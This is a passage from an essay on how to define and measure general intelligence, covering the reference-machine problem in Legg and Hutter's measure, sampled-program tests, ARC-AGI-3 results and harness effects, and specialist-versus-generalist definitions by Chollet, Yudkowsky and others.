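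### A reference machine for any policy

Hibbard's construction needs a specialist that is good at something. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) instead start from any policy a computer could follow, even "always do nothing", and find a machine on which that policy scores close to the maximum.

1. Take the usual weighted mixture of all environments, $\xi$.
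2. Define a new environment $\nu$. It behaves just like $\xi$ for as long as the agent does what the chosen policy would do. After the first departure it pays 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell".
3. Pick a small number $\varepsilon$ and form a new mixture, $\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. This corresponds to a universal machine on which $\nu$ has a very short program.
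4. Score agents with $\xi'$ instead of $\xi$.

Suppose that doing nothing has an expected reward of 0.2 under $\xi$, and that $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Under $\xi'$ the idle agent scores $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.005 \times 0.2 = 0.101$. An agent that starts with any other action gets nothing from $\nu$ and at most 0.005 from the rest. So even the most capable general agent scores at most about a twentieth as much as the idle agent, unless it also starts by doing nothing. Although 0.101 is not high in itself, it is close to the highest score available on this machine because every alternative has become worse.

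Leike and Hutter call these weights a "dogmatic prior" because of their effect on AIXI, the agent that maximises universal intelligence. With these weights, AIXI expects any departure from the policy to lead to disaster, so it follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never learns that the disaster would not happen, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ produce identical observations as long as it follows the policy. An AIXI built on one reference machine can therefore score close to the minimum on another.

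They also construct a machine on which No Free Lunch holds again, for agents that live for a fixed number of rounds, $m$, and a version of the score that counts programs. Every program begins with $m$ extra digits, which the machine uses to scramble the agent's actions. All strings of $m$ digits have the same weight, so each action leads to the same consequences on average and all policies score the same. Whether weights that shrink with program length avoid No Free Lunch therefore depends on the machine.

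Legg and Hutter's conclusion that specialists rank low holds provided that the specialist's environment takes a long program on the chosen machine. A machine with chess built in would fail this condition for a chess specialist. Nobody would seriously propose such a machine, and the example doesn't show that sensible machines give different rankings, but it does show that the formula alone doesn't make breadth count. Breadth counts because whoever applies the formula picks a machine that doesn't have particular environments like chess built in.

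### Why a constant difference can change rankings

The usual defence is that program lengths on two universal machines $U$ and $U'$ never differ by more than a constant $c$:

$$|K_U(\mu) - K_{U'}(\mu)| \le c$$

Because the weights are $2^{-K}$, a nine-bit change in $K$ can multiply a weight by 512. The same change would hardly affect a measurement of complexity for a string whose shortest program has a million bits.

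In the earlier example with four environments, chess had a 12-bit program and the chess specialist scored 0.0971. On a machine where chess needs only three bits and the other programs keep their lengths, the specialist scores 0.222 and overtakes the two-step learner, which scores 0.206. Smaller changes can reverse closer rankings. If the simplest environment's program were one bit shorter and the alternating environment's two bits longer, the repeat-or-switch rule, which resembles what a swimming bacterium does, would score 0.286 and the learner 0.280. These changes total only three bits, so it would be hard to call the machine unnatural because of them.

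Changing the machine affects prediction much less. Leike and Hutter explain that the number of mistakes a universal predictor makes on a computable sequence has a bound proportional to the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine adds only a constant to that bound, even if the sequence is infinite. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives a similar result for trained predictors that only approximate the ideal. The guarantee on their average performance keeps its form on a different machine, but the term that multiplies the approximation error can grow by a factor of the order of $4^c$, or about 260,000 when $c$ is nine.

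An agent that acts is worse off than a predictor, because one wrong action can trap it permanently. It also can't explore for long without losing reward, since early rewards count. It has to rely on its initial weights when it knows least, and if those weights discourage exploration, it never gathers the evidence that would correct them. Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem is possible for AIXI.

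*Realism about the external world* (2026), which uses the same mathematics, accepts only predictions that hold on every universal machine. Applied to intelligence, this rule would leave no rankings. One agent outranks another on every machine only if there is no environment where it does worse, and Leike and Hutter prove that no policy dominates another in this way. For any two policies that differ at some point, they describe an environment that leads both to that point, then gives one full reward and the other none. A machine like Hibbard's can give that environment nearly all the weight.

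One standard that does not depend on the machine is whether an agent's average shortfall from the best possible reward eventually disappears in every environment. An agent called BayesExp, which is AIXI with extra exploration, meets it. But agents can only pass or fail this standard, so it does not measure degrees of intelligence. An agent can also pass by walking into a trap, because once it is trapped even the best available reward is low. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that it expects will lose it a great deal of reward.

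### Restricting the choice to natural machines

If some choice of machine is unavoidable, the most modest repair is to exclude contrived ones. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting how many states and symbols the machine may have. The physicist Markus Müller looked for a mathematical criterion. He imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with a higher probability for machines that are easier to simulate, but this process does not settle into a stable distribution.

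Another idea is to require that the proposed machine and some trusted machine can each simulate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter object that somebody still has to choose the trusted machine. Their results also suggest that a limit on the length of these simulation programs would exclude machines rigged for complicated policies more reliably than machines rigged for trivial ones. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the rigged machine needs at most seven extra bits to run the original machine's programs. To simulate the rigged machine, the original machine needs a fixed overhead plus the favoured policy's program, which is tiny for "always do nothing".

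Averaging over universal machines doesn't avoid the problem of choosing one either, because the weights must also be chosen, and they determine the mixture just as the choice of a single machine would. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) gives every universal machine some weight, mixes their predictions, and proves that this produces the same set of mixtures as single machines do. Young's subject is prediction, but universal intelligence relies on the same type of mixture.

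*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) relies on convention, holding that the specific choice of machine should matter little for induction if everyone can agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would settle on because they expect others to. A convention would let two laboratories compare their scores. But choosing a different machine could change which of two agents scores higher, whereas switching from metres to feet doesn't change which of two people is taller.

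Genewein and colleagues call the simplicity weights "not an arbitrary choice" and derive them from first principles in algorithmic information theory. Their derivation supports halving the weight for each extra bit, but it doesn't settle which machine to use when counting the bits. The result is therefore a family of measures, and picking one gives up some of the neutrality that made the formula attractive.

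### Weighting by the real world

Hibbard would rather move the measure closer to the physical world. His revised version takes environments from an ordinary programming language and sets both a minimum and a maximum program length, so that a few tiny programs can't dominate. Actions and observations are numbers, so similar actions often have similar results, which gives an agent something to learn from. Hibbard accepts that these choices make the measure favor environments like ours. He thinks it should, since people get their idea of intelligence from using their minds in this world.

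The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes the tilt explicit. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, defines "pragmatic general intelligence" as an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, relative to chosen distributions over both. As *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) restates it, one distribution, $\nu(\mu)$, gives the weight of each environment, and another, $\gamma(g,\mu)$, gives the weight of goal $g$ in environment $\mu$. Leaving aside how long the agent has for each goal, the score is

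$$\sum_{\mu,\,g} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,V_{\mu,g}^{\pi}$$

where $V_{\mu,g}^{\pi}$ is how well the agent can expect to do at $g$ in $\mu$. A second version adjusts for the computing effort that the agent spends. Goertzel also proposes a separate "degree of generality" to distinguish broad systems from narrow ones, so breadth need not depend entirely on the weights.

Humans score better under this version, because their brains suit human senses and they might do poorly in most computable environments. But it is no longer meant to cover every possible agent on one scale, and someone has to specify what the real world contains. Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, had suggested basing the weights on embodied social interaction, to avoid both "excessive mathematical generality" and "excessive anthropomorphism". That is a reasonable choice for people and perhaps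 for apes. If the weights instead reflected how often living things on earth face each kind of situation, microbes would determine them because they are so numerous, and much of the score would depend on finding food in water and soil.

### Weighting by difficulty or by human relevance

Another fix is to give hard tasks more weight. Hibbard points out that Occam's razor favors short programs as solutions, but an intelligence measure uses programs as the problems, and longer programs tend to be harder problems. The weights over an infinite set of programs must eventually shrink toward zero, but in his finite version they can grow with complexity.

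The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test consists of letter-sequence problems ranked in difficulty by a complexity measure that includes running time. Legg and Hutter report that each problem has one answer much simpler than the alternatives, which makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. The test is narrow in scope, however, because the person taking it only has to work out patterns, not act on anything.

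Weighting environments by difficulty also weakens the penalty on specialists. If chess counted double in the earlier equal-weight average because it is hard, the chess specialist would score higher than the two-step learner, as it did when the tester added a second chess opponent.

The last option is to count only what matters to people. OpenAI's charter describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Such definitions fit many practical purposes, but they are little use for assessing a dog or a bacterium, and they still need weights for different human activities. Someone who holds down a job, raises children and mends a bicycle gets credit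 only for the job under these definitions.

### Do the weights express values?

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, discuss both of these job-based definitions and argue that every definition of AGI rests on what some group of people considers valuable. This is because intelligence, like health, is a "thick" concept, which both describes and evaluates, so calling behaviour intelligent partly means approving of it. For example, one proposed test requires a machine to make coffee in an average American home, while a prominent framework for grading AGI leaves out physical tasks, and they regard either decision as a judgement about which abilities matter. They don't consider such judgements a defect, but they want researchers to state them openly and more people to have a say in them.

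Their argument is about definitions of AGI, but it applies fairly easily to weights on environments. Legg and Hutter observe that the way a human intelligence test combines scores on different kinds of problems reflects culture, values and theoretical outlook. They also state that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria", yet its weights combine scores from different environments just as a test combines scores from different kinds of problems.

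Blili-Hamelin and colleagues seem to be right when the scope is limited to environments relevant to humans, because no fact settles whether mending a bicycle should count for more than drafting a contract. Their argument is weaker against someone who prefers a reference machine with few states and symbols. The facts don't settle that preference either, but it is closer to Carnap's criterion of simplicity than to an ethical or political judgement.

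Once the weights are fixed, an agent's score is no longer a matter of opinion. A price index works the same way. Which of two cities is more expensive can depend on the basket of goods, but once statisticians have fixed the basket, the answer depends only on prices. If everything costs more in one city, that city is more expensive whatever the basket. Similarly, in the earlier example, the two-step learner does at least as well as the random agent in all four environments, so it scores at least as high under any weighting. Its lead over the chess specialist, however, depends on how much weight chess gets.

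## Do tests of breadth separate simple agents from sophisticated ones?

Legg and Hutter ranked their agents by reasoning about them, without running any. Later researchers ran agents in many environments and measured their rewards. Simple learning rules have sometimes scored about as well as sophisticated agents on these tests, though they should score much lower if intelligence depends on breadth.

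### Random programs as environments

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned universal intelligence into a test that a computer can run, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They avoid calculating Kolmogorov complexity by generating programs at random, symbol by symbol, and running each one as an environment. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so simpler environments automatically count for more, and the score is a plain average:

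$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) := \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}_{p_i}^{\pi}$$

Here $N$ is the number of sampled programs and $\hat{V}_{p_i}^{\pi}$ is the reward the agent collects in one run of program $p_i$. If several programs produce the same environment, all of them add to its weight, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula counts only the shortest. Not having to find the shortest program saves a vast amount of computing. A computer had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program for the C-Test, Hernández-Orallo's letter-sequence test.

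Legg and Veness write the environments in BF, a programming language with eight instructions, and add a ninth that produces a random symbol. In each round, the program can read the agent's recent actions, and it writes a reward between −100 and +100 and an observation. They discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a round, so they never have to find out whether it would run forever.

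For example, the program `,..` reads the agent's latest action and writes it out twice, as the reward and as the observation. If the symbols run from 0 to 4, action 4 earns +100 and action 0 earns −100. A random agent averages zero. If the repeat-or-switch rule from the earlier example keeps any action that earns a positive reward, it settles on 3 or 4 and averages 75. A learner that finds the best action but still acts at random a tenth of the time averages 90.

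An extra bit at the start of each program determines whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards. An environment that gives a reward of +100 whatever the agent does therefore has a twin that always gives −100, and the two cancel out. As a result, the random agent has an expected score of zero, whereas it scores above zero in Legg and Hutter's formula. Any agent that ignores its rewards also has an expected score of zero, however elaborate it is, because it behaves identically in both twins. Deep Blue is such an agent, so its expected score would be zero even if the sample included chess.

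The agents in the experiment ranged from random choice to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. The simplest learner, Freq, tracks the average reward for each action and ignores its observations. Several others use *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in a new situation $s'$, the agent adjusts its estimate:

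$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. The basic version is Q(0). A variant, Q(λ), also passes credit back to earlier actions, and HLQ(λ) does this and sets its own learning rate.

In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents scored, from lowest to highest, Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. Legg and Veness used 10,000 samples for each agent except MC-AIXI, which needs far more computation. They plot the scores and draw their conclusions from the order rather than from particular margins. The order matched their expectations and stayed the same when they changed the number of symbols, the computation limit and the layout of the output. These changes are mild compared with building chess into the machine, and Legg and Veness describe their choice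 of BF as a single data point.

MC-AIXI ranked lower in shorter runs. It builds a *world model*, an internal representation it uses to predict the results of its actions, and a complex world model takes a long time to learn. Legg and Veness tried to modify the agent to do well in short runs too, but failed. More planning effort consistently raised its score. Increasing its memory depth beyond eight did not seem to help further, although the error bars were too wide to be sure.

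### People and Q-learning in the same environments

A test with 100,000 rounds per environment is too long for a person. At four seconds an action, a single environment would take more than four and a half days without sleep. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposes an "anytime" test intended for people, animals and machines of any speed. Its difficulty adapts to the examinee, and the examiner can stop at any moment and still get a rough score, which becomes more accurate with more time. The test also gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's measure does.

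Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require environments to be balanced, so that random actions earn zero reward on average, and to keep responding to what the agent does. The second condition rules out the "hell" that Leike and Hutter used to manipulate the scores, because no action can trap the agent in a place where its choices no longer matter.

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) tested 20 people from a university department and a Q-learning program on a simplified version of the test, without the adaptive difficulty. The seven environments had three to nine randomly connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved among the cells in a fixed, repeating pattern and left positive or negative rewards behind. The player could see everything but had to work out which character was which and where the rewards would appear. The smallest environment allowed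 20 moves and the largest 80.

On a scale from −1 to 1, the people averaged 0.237 and the program averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant ($P = 0.506$). A 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the reported test statistic, runs from about 0.05 in the people's favour to about 0.09 in the program's. With only 20 people, the experiment can't establish that the two were equal, but it makes a large human lead unlikely.

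The program kept level with people partly because it had an advantage: Insa-Cabrera and colleagues chose its settings by trying 400 combinations on environments of the same kind. With the chosen discount rate of 0.35, a reward three steps later counts for only about 4% of its value. That the program did as well as people while hardly looking ahead suggests that planning was of little use in these environments.

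The tests also drew on little of what people know. The designers used neutral symbols so that players couldn't, for instance, recognize Evil by a skull and crossbones. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, so players didn't need social reasoning, and learning one pattern helped little with the next. Both people and the program did worse as the patterns became more complex, with a correlation between complexity and reward of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for the program. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubt that this difference means people would outperform the program in harder environments, because people found some of the most complex patterns very difficult.

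They conclude that a better test would give more weight to environments where knowledge accumulates and where other agents respond. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) moved toward such a test in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, where they placed several learning algorithms among other agents, in both cooperation and competition.

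### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, lets players build up knowledge within each environment. The foundation's co-founder François Chollet proposed the definition of intelligence as efficient learning that was among Chen's six candidates. The test consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, and nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. The instructions tell AI models only that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win. Players therefore have to discover a goal the designer has set, rather than choose their own.

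The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, but they rely on basic knowledge that people share, such as the fact that objects persist and can block one another. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The Foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. These contain 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that learn such games by writing programs. The Foundation reserves the other 110 games for official testing and competitions.

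If a fairly typical successful human needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model scores $(h/a)^2$ for that level, with a cap to limit the benefit of beating the human. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a model that plays the first two levels as efficiently as the human and then gets stuck scores 20%. That is slightly less than the 25% it would get for finishing the whole game with twice as many actions as the human.

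Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error, and the designers also tried to remove games that a simple agent could win by luck. They set a limit that random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They allowed more luck on introductory levels, and in one game random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

The Foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. It does not mean that an average person would score 100% on the models' scale. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%. These are revised figures from April. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave slightly different figures in March, with Gemini highest at 0.37%.

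Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed low at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Opus 5 may have become more capable in general, or only better at this kind of game. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, it no longer led but tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on puzzle games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The ARC Prize Foundation had already suspected something similar with its older tests. While solving one of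 those puzzles, Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, which the prompt had not mentioned.

### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same 55 games. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that sends the game to the model and returns the model's actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model decides what to write in the notes it carries forward through the game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

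| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, but this explains almost none of the gap. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning effort set to "none" in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

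OpenAI had raised this problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the games after solving longstanding open problems in mathematics. The official harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every action. With its reasoning retained and its conversations condensed, Sol scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly five times the official score of 7.8%, but OpenAI claims a tripling, so the two scores may not come from the same games.

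Legg and Hutter's framework helps explain why the same model gets two scores. The framework scores policies, and the model has a different policy in each harness because it loses part of its history in the Standard harness. A person playing these games remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter seems closer to the human test in this respect. ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, because it tests every company's model under the same conditions.

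A harness can also supply the strategy itself, which is a stronger reason not to credit the model with the result. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use and rejects software custom-made for the test. By that standard, Astra's 99.9% with its normal memory is legitimate, but the fair comparison with Sol's 7.8% is 62.7%.

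With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. But ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the game, not the computing done between them. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid human participants roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Wang, who ties intelligence to working with limited resources, could reasonably object to calling Astra more efficient than the human players.

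Later models have scored at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, then 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. These scores are probably comparable with Astra's 99.9%, not its 62.7%. ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world.

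### What a close score can mean

Two agents can score alike because the test is too hard or too easy to separate them. In March 2026, Opus 4.6 scored about half a percentage point above an agent that presses keys at random, which scores close to zero. The games were too hard for both, at least under the conditions of the test. By November, the best models all had similar scores near the top of the scale. Scores can also be similar when agents have too little time, as MC-AIXI's short runs show.

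The tie between people and Q-learning is harder to interpret. Legg and Veness suspect that it arose because the environments consisted of simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. They also object that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not sample programs from a universal language, so the test was far from measuring universal intelligence. On this view, people might have scored higher than Q-learning on a test closer to universal intelligence.

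Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blame the universal distribution, which favours short programs. They argue that it gives high probability to very simple patterns and leaves out rich interaction even when an environment is complex. If they are right, a more faithful test would produce the same tie, because the tie follows from the definition.

To settle this, researchers could bring the test closer to the definition, with more environments, longer runs and a universal language, and see whether the gap widens. The AIQ does this for software agents and ranks them in the expected order, but it suggests that the gaps may be modest. Almost 40% of the environment programs that Legg and Veness generated had ten symbols or fewer. Suppose a simple agent does as well as a sophisticated one in those environments and half as well in the rest. If similar rewards are available throughout, the simple agent will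 get about 70% of the sophisticated agent's score. Better sampling would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't lower it.

The more confident we are that the simple agent is much less intelligent, the more such a result counts against the definition. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues reject their own result partly because they "do not consider Q-learning very intelligent". In an article for The Conversation, the test's designers add that such results show their tests are falsifiable. Rejecting the result on this ground is a reasonable use of Carnap's criterion of similarity, and few people would accept that a small table of estimates matches a human mind. But if researchers revise the test whenever it contradicts their ranking of agents, its agreement with that ranking is no longer independent evidence.

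The same caution applies to large gaps. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 removed games that random play could win and kept games that people could finish, so a simple rule scores near zero partly because of that selection. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scores nearly as high as Gemini 4 Argon on ARC-AGI-1, the original puzzle test (96.5% against 98.5%), but far lower on ARC-AGI-3 (2.55% against 97.46%).

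## Is competence in one environment intelligence?

Inkling 2 Small solves nearly every puzzle in one test and almost none of the games in a later one. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, such uneven skill earns a low but nonzero score. Some critics think specialists deserve more credit. Others deny that skill in one environment is intelligence at all.

### The case for the specialist

We often call someone clever because she does one difficult thing very well. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin want a definition of intelligence to fit this usage. They accept most of Wang's account, in which intelligence is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, but they point out that some capable agents rarely run short of either.

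Crosby and Shevlin give the example of the bee, which navigates by landmarks and the sun, uses the polarisation of light on overcast days, and keeps track of its own speed and direction. With so many overlapping methods, it seldom lacks the information it needs to get home. Wang's definition might therefore exclude it, but Crosby and Shevlin think having such a range of methods is a sign of intelligence, and they call such agents "Resilient Experts". They also describe a "Fragile Genius", a composer of dazzling symphonies who can't reliably feed or dress himself. They add that most of us are a little like the composer, because few of us could find food or build a shelter without society.

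Crosby and Shevlin propose giving credit for success at complex tasks, not for every success, while keeping Wang's emphasis on insufficient knowledge and resources as the unifying theme. Nematode worms also thrive, but their goals are simple and their surroundings stable.

The composer is weaker evidence for this than he seems. Nobody is born able to write a symphony, so he must have learned, and in humans that kind of learning usually goes with other abilities. The bee is better evidence, but it impresses us because it can find its way in sun or cloud, over familiar or unfamiliar ground. A bee that could steer only by the sun, and lived where clouds never formed, would get home just as often, but few people would think it as clever. So even the case for calling a specialist intelligent seems to depend on its handling varied conditions, though only within one task.

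### The wasp that repeats herself

Another insect, the *Sphex* wasp, became the standard example of competence without intelligence. The female drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In the story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres away while she is inside. She drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The experimenter moves the cricket forty times, and each time she repeats the routine.

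Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous among philosophers and cognitive scientists. In *The Sphex Story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced its history and found that people had repeated it well beyond the evidence. The nineteenth-century naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who made the original observation, also watched wasps from another colony that skipped the inspection after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in. Later experiments also gave mixed results, but the popular version includes only the forty repetitions.

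So the story is poor evidence that insects are rigid. It still works as a hypothetical case, because most people would think less of a wasp that really did repeat the routine forever. But even this wasp may not be making much of a mistake, since neither she nor her ancestors had ever encountered a person who keeps moving crickets. The experiment seems revealing because it puts her in a situation that her routine did not evolve to handle.

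### Optimisation power

One way to make "doing something difficult" precise is to ask how unlikely the result would have been by chance. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from an agent's preferences and a set of possible outcomes. He finds the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own lights, as the outcome $x$ it achieved. *Optimisation power* expresses that fraction in bits:

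$$\text{power}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

Someone who sorts ten pebbles by weight picks the one correct order out of 3,628,800, which is about 22 bits. Sorting twenty pebbles takes about 61 bits. If some outcomes are more likely than others, we add up probabilities instead of counting outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) bases those probabilities on what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action.

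One reader of the essay objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely things. Another compared an agent that climbs the only hill in a landscape with an agent that finds the highest peak among many. If the landscapes are the same size, both agents get the same number of bits, although finding the highest of many peaks seems to require a more powerful search. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the result, not the effort of searching for it. He also defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as the number of bits in an arbitrary domain.

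A magic wand shows why he needs the extra words. Suppose the wand turns anything it touches to gold, and nobody can stop it. Chairs almost never turn into gold by chance, so if we say the wand prefers gold, it has enormous optimisation power. Yet nobody would call it intelligent, even though it works in every room, on every object and in any weather.

The wand can make gold in a wide range of surroundings, but it can't achieve any other goal, such as making silver or finding a lost key. This matters a great deal in Legg and Hutter's framework, where the environment fixes the goal and most environments reward something other than gold. A definition based on breadth therefore has to require a variety of goals as well as surroundings.

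Yudkowsky also has a reason not to treat the wand as an agent. Talk of goals is useful when we can predict where a process will end up but not how it will get there. For example, we can be confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without knowing what her next move will be. But if a coin always lands heads, we gain nothing by saying that it *wants* to land heads. Likewise, we can predict everything the wand does from the fact that it turns things to gold, so saying that it has a preference doesn't help.

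Requiring intelligence to be "cross-domain" also counts against animals that build only one kind of structure. A beaver builds dams and a bee builds honeycomb, but neither could build what the other does. In Yudkowsky's example, a person could watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is the wrong measure of intelligence, because a developer can get a system to perform well at almost any fixed task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice data. The system's performance may then depend more on what the developer supplied than on how well the system learns.

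Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. He measures three quantities, each as a fraction of the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

- *priors*: how much of that program the system already contains when it starts;
- *experience*: how much relevant information it receives while learning, where information that it fails to absorb can count again later;
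- *generalisation difficulty*: how much of the program remains unexplained by the shortest program that does best in the training situations.

For one task and one course of training, and leaving out the weights and averages, a system's credit is

$$\text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Suppose two systems become equally skilled at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. One has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.4, so its credit is its skill times 1. The other has priors of 0.9 and experience of 1.6, so its credit is its skill times 0.2. If the training already covers everything in the test, the generalisation difficulty is zero and neither system gets any credit.

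Deep Blue acquires hardly any skill, because its engineers supplied its knowledge of chess. Yudkowsky gives a related reason why such machines don't impress people. Deep Blue has to search afresh in every game, but people who know that one program played them all give credit for the one-time work of writing it.

Chollet's definition doesn't specify how wide the range of tasks must be. A program that mastered each new variant of chess after three games would be very intelligent within that range. So on his account, skill in one environment isn't intelligence, but fast learning across a narrow range of tasks is a narrow kind of intelligence. His formula also relies on shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly, and the result depends on the choice of reference machine here too.

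The psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai propose a similar restriction in *Defining Intelligence* (2024). They define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a *novel* goal successfully, through perception and cognition in humans and through computation in machines. They classify good performance after training on similar problems as achievement or expertise. They concluded that the evidence at the time showed artificial achievement and expertise more than artificial intelligence.

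### How many environments is one?

The number of environments an agent succeeds in depends on how we describe its situation, so counting them doesn't settle whether it is a specialist or a generalist.

Take any list of environments $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$ and give them probabilities $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that add up to 1. Now define a new environment that picks one member of the list at random before the first round, doesn't announce which one it picked, and behaves like that member from then on. This is a single rule for producing observations and rewards, so it is a single environment in the formal sense. An agent's expected reward in it is

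$$V_{\text{joined}}^{\pi} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i V_{\mu_i}^{\pi}$$

which is exactly the weighted average of its rewards across the list.

Suppose the joined version of the two-coin game chooses with equal probability between fair coins and coins that land heads 80% of the time. Always guessing one head averages 41 cents a round (the mean of 50 and 32), and always guessing two heads averages 44.5 (the mean of 25 and 64). A player who keeps a tally and works out which coins she has will approach 57 cents. The advantage she had from doing well in two separate environments is now an advantage within a single environment.

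The same reasoning applies to universal intelligence. As the section on scoring explained, an agent's score equals its expected reward in $\xi$, the mixture of all computable environments. In effect, $\xi$ is a single joined environment, although it isn't computable and so isn't one of the environments in the mixture. The best-known measure of breadth is therefore also a measure of competence in a single environment. Life on earth is a single environment too, if an environment is everything an agent interacts with, so a person who holds down a job, raises children and mends a bicycle has succeeded in only one environment.

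We can split environments as easily as we can join them. We could treat chess as a separate environment for every opponent, or for each of the 960 starting positions in Fischer random chess. Joined environments often take a longer program to describe, but that is a reason to call them artificial only if there is some natural length at which one environment becomes two. I don't know of any proposal for what that length would be.

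### What to count instead

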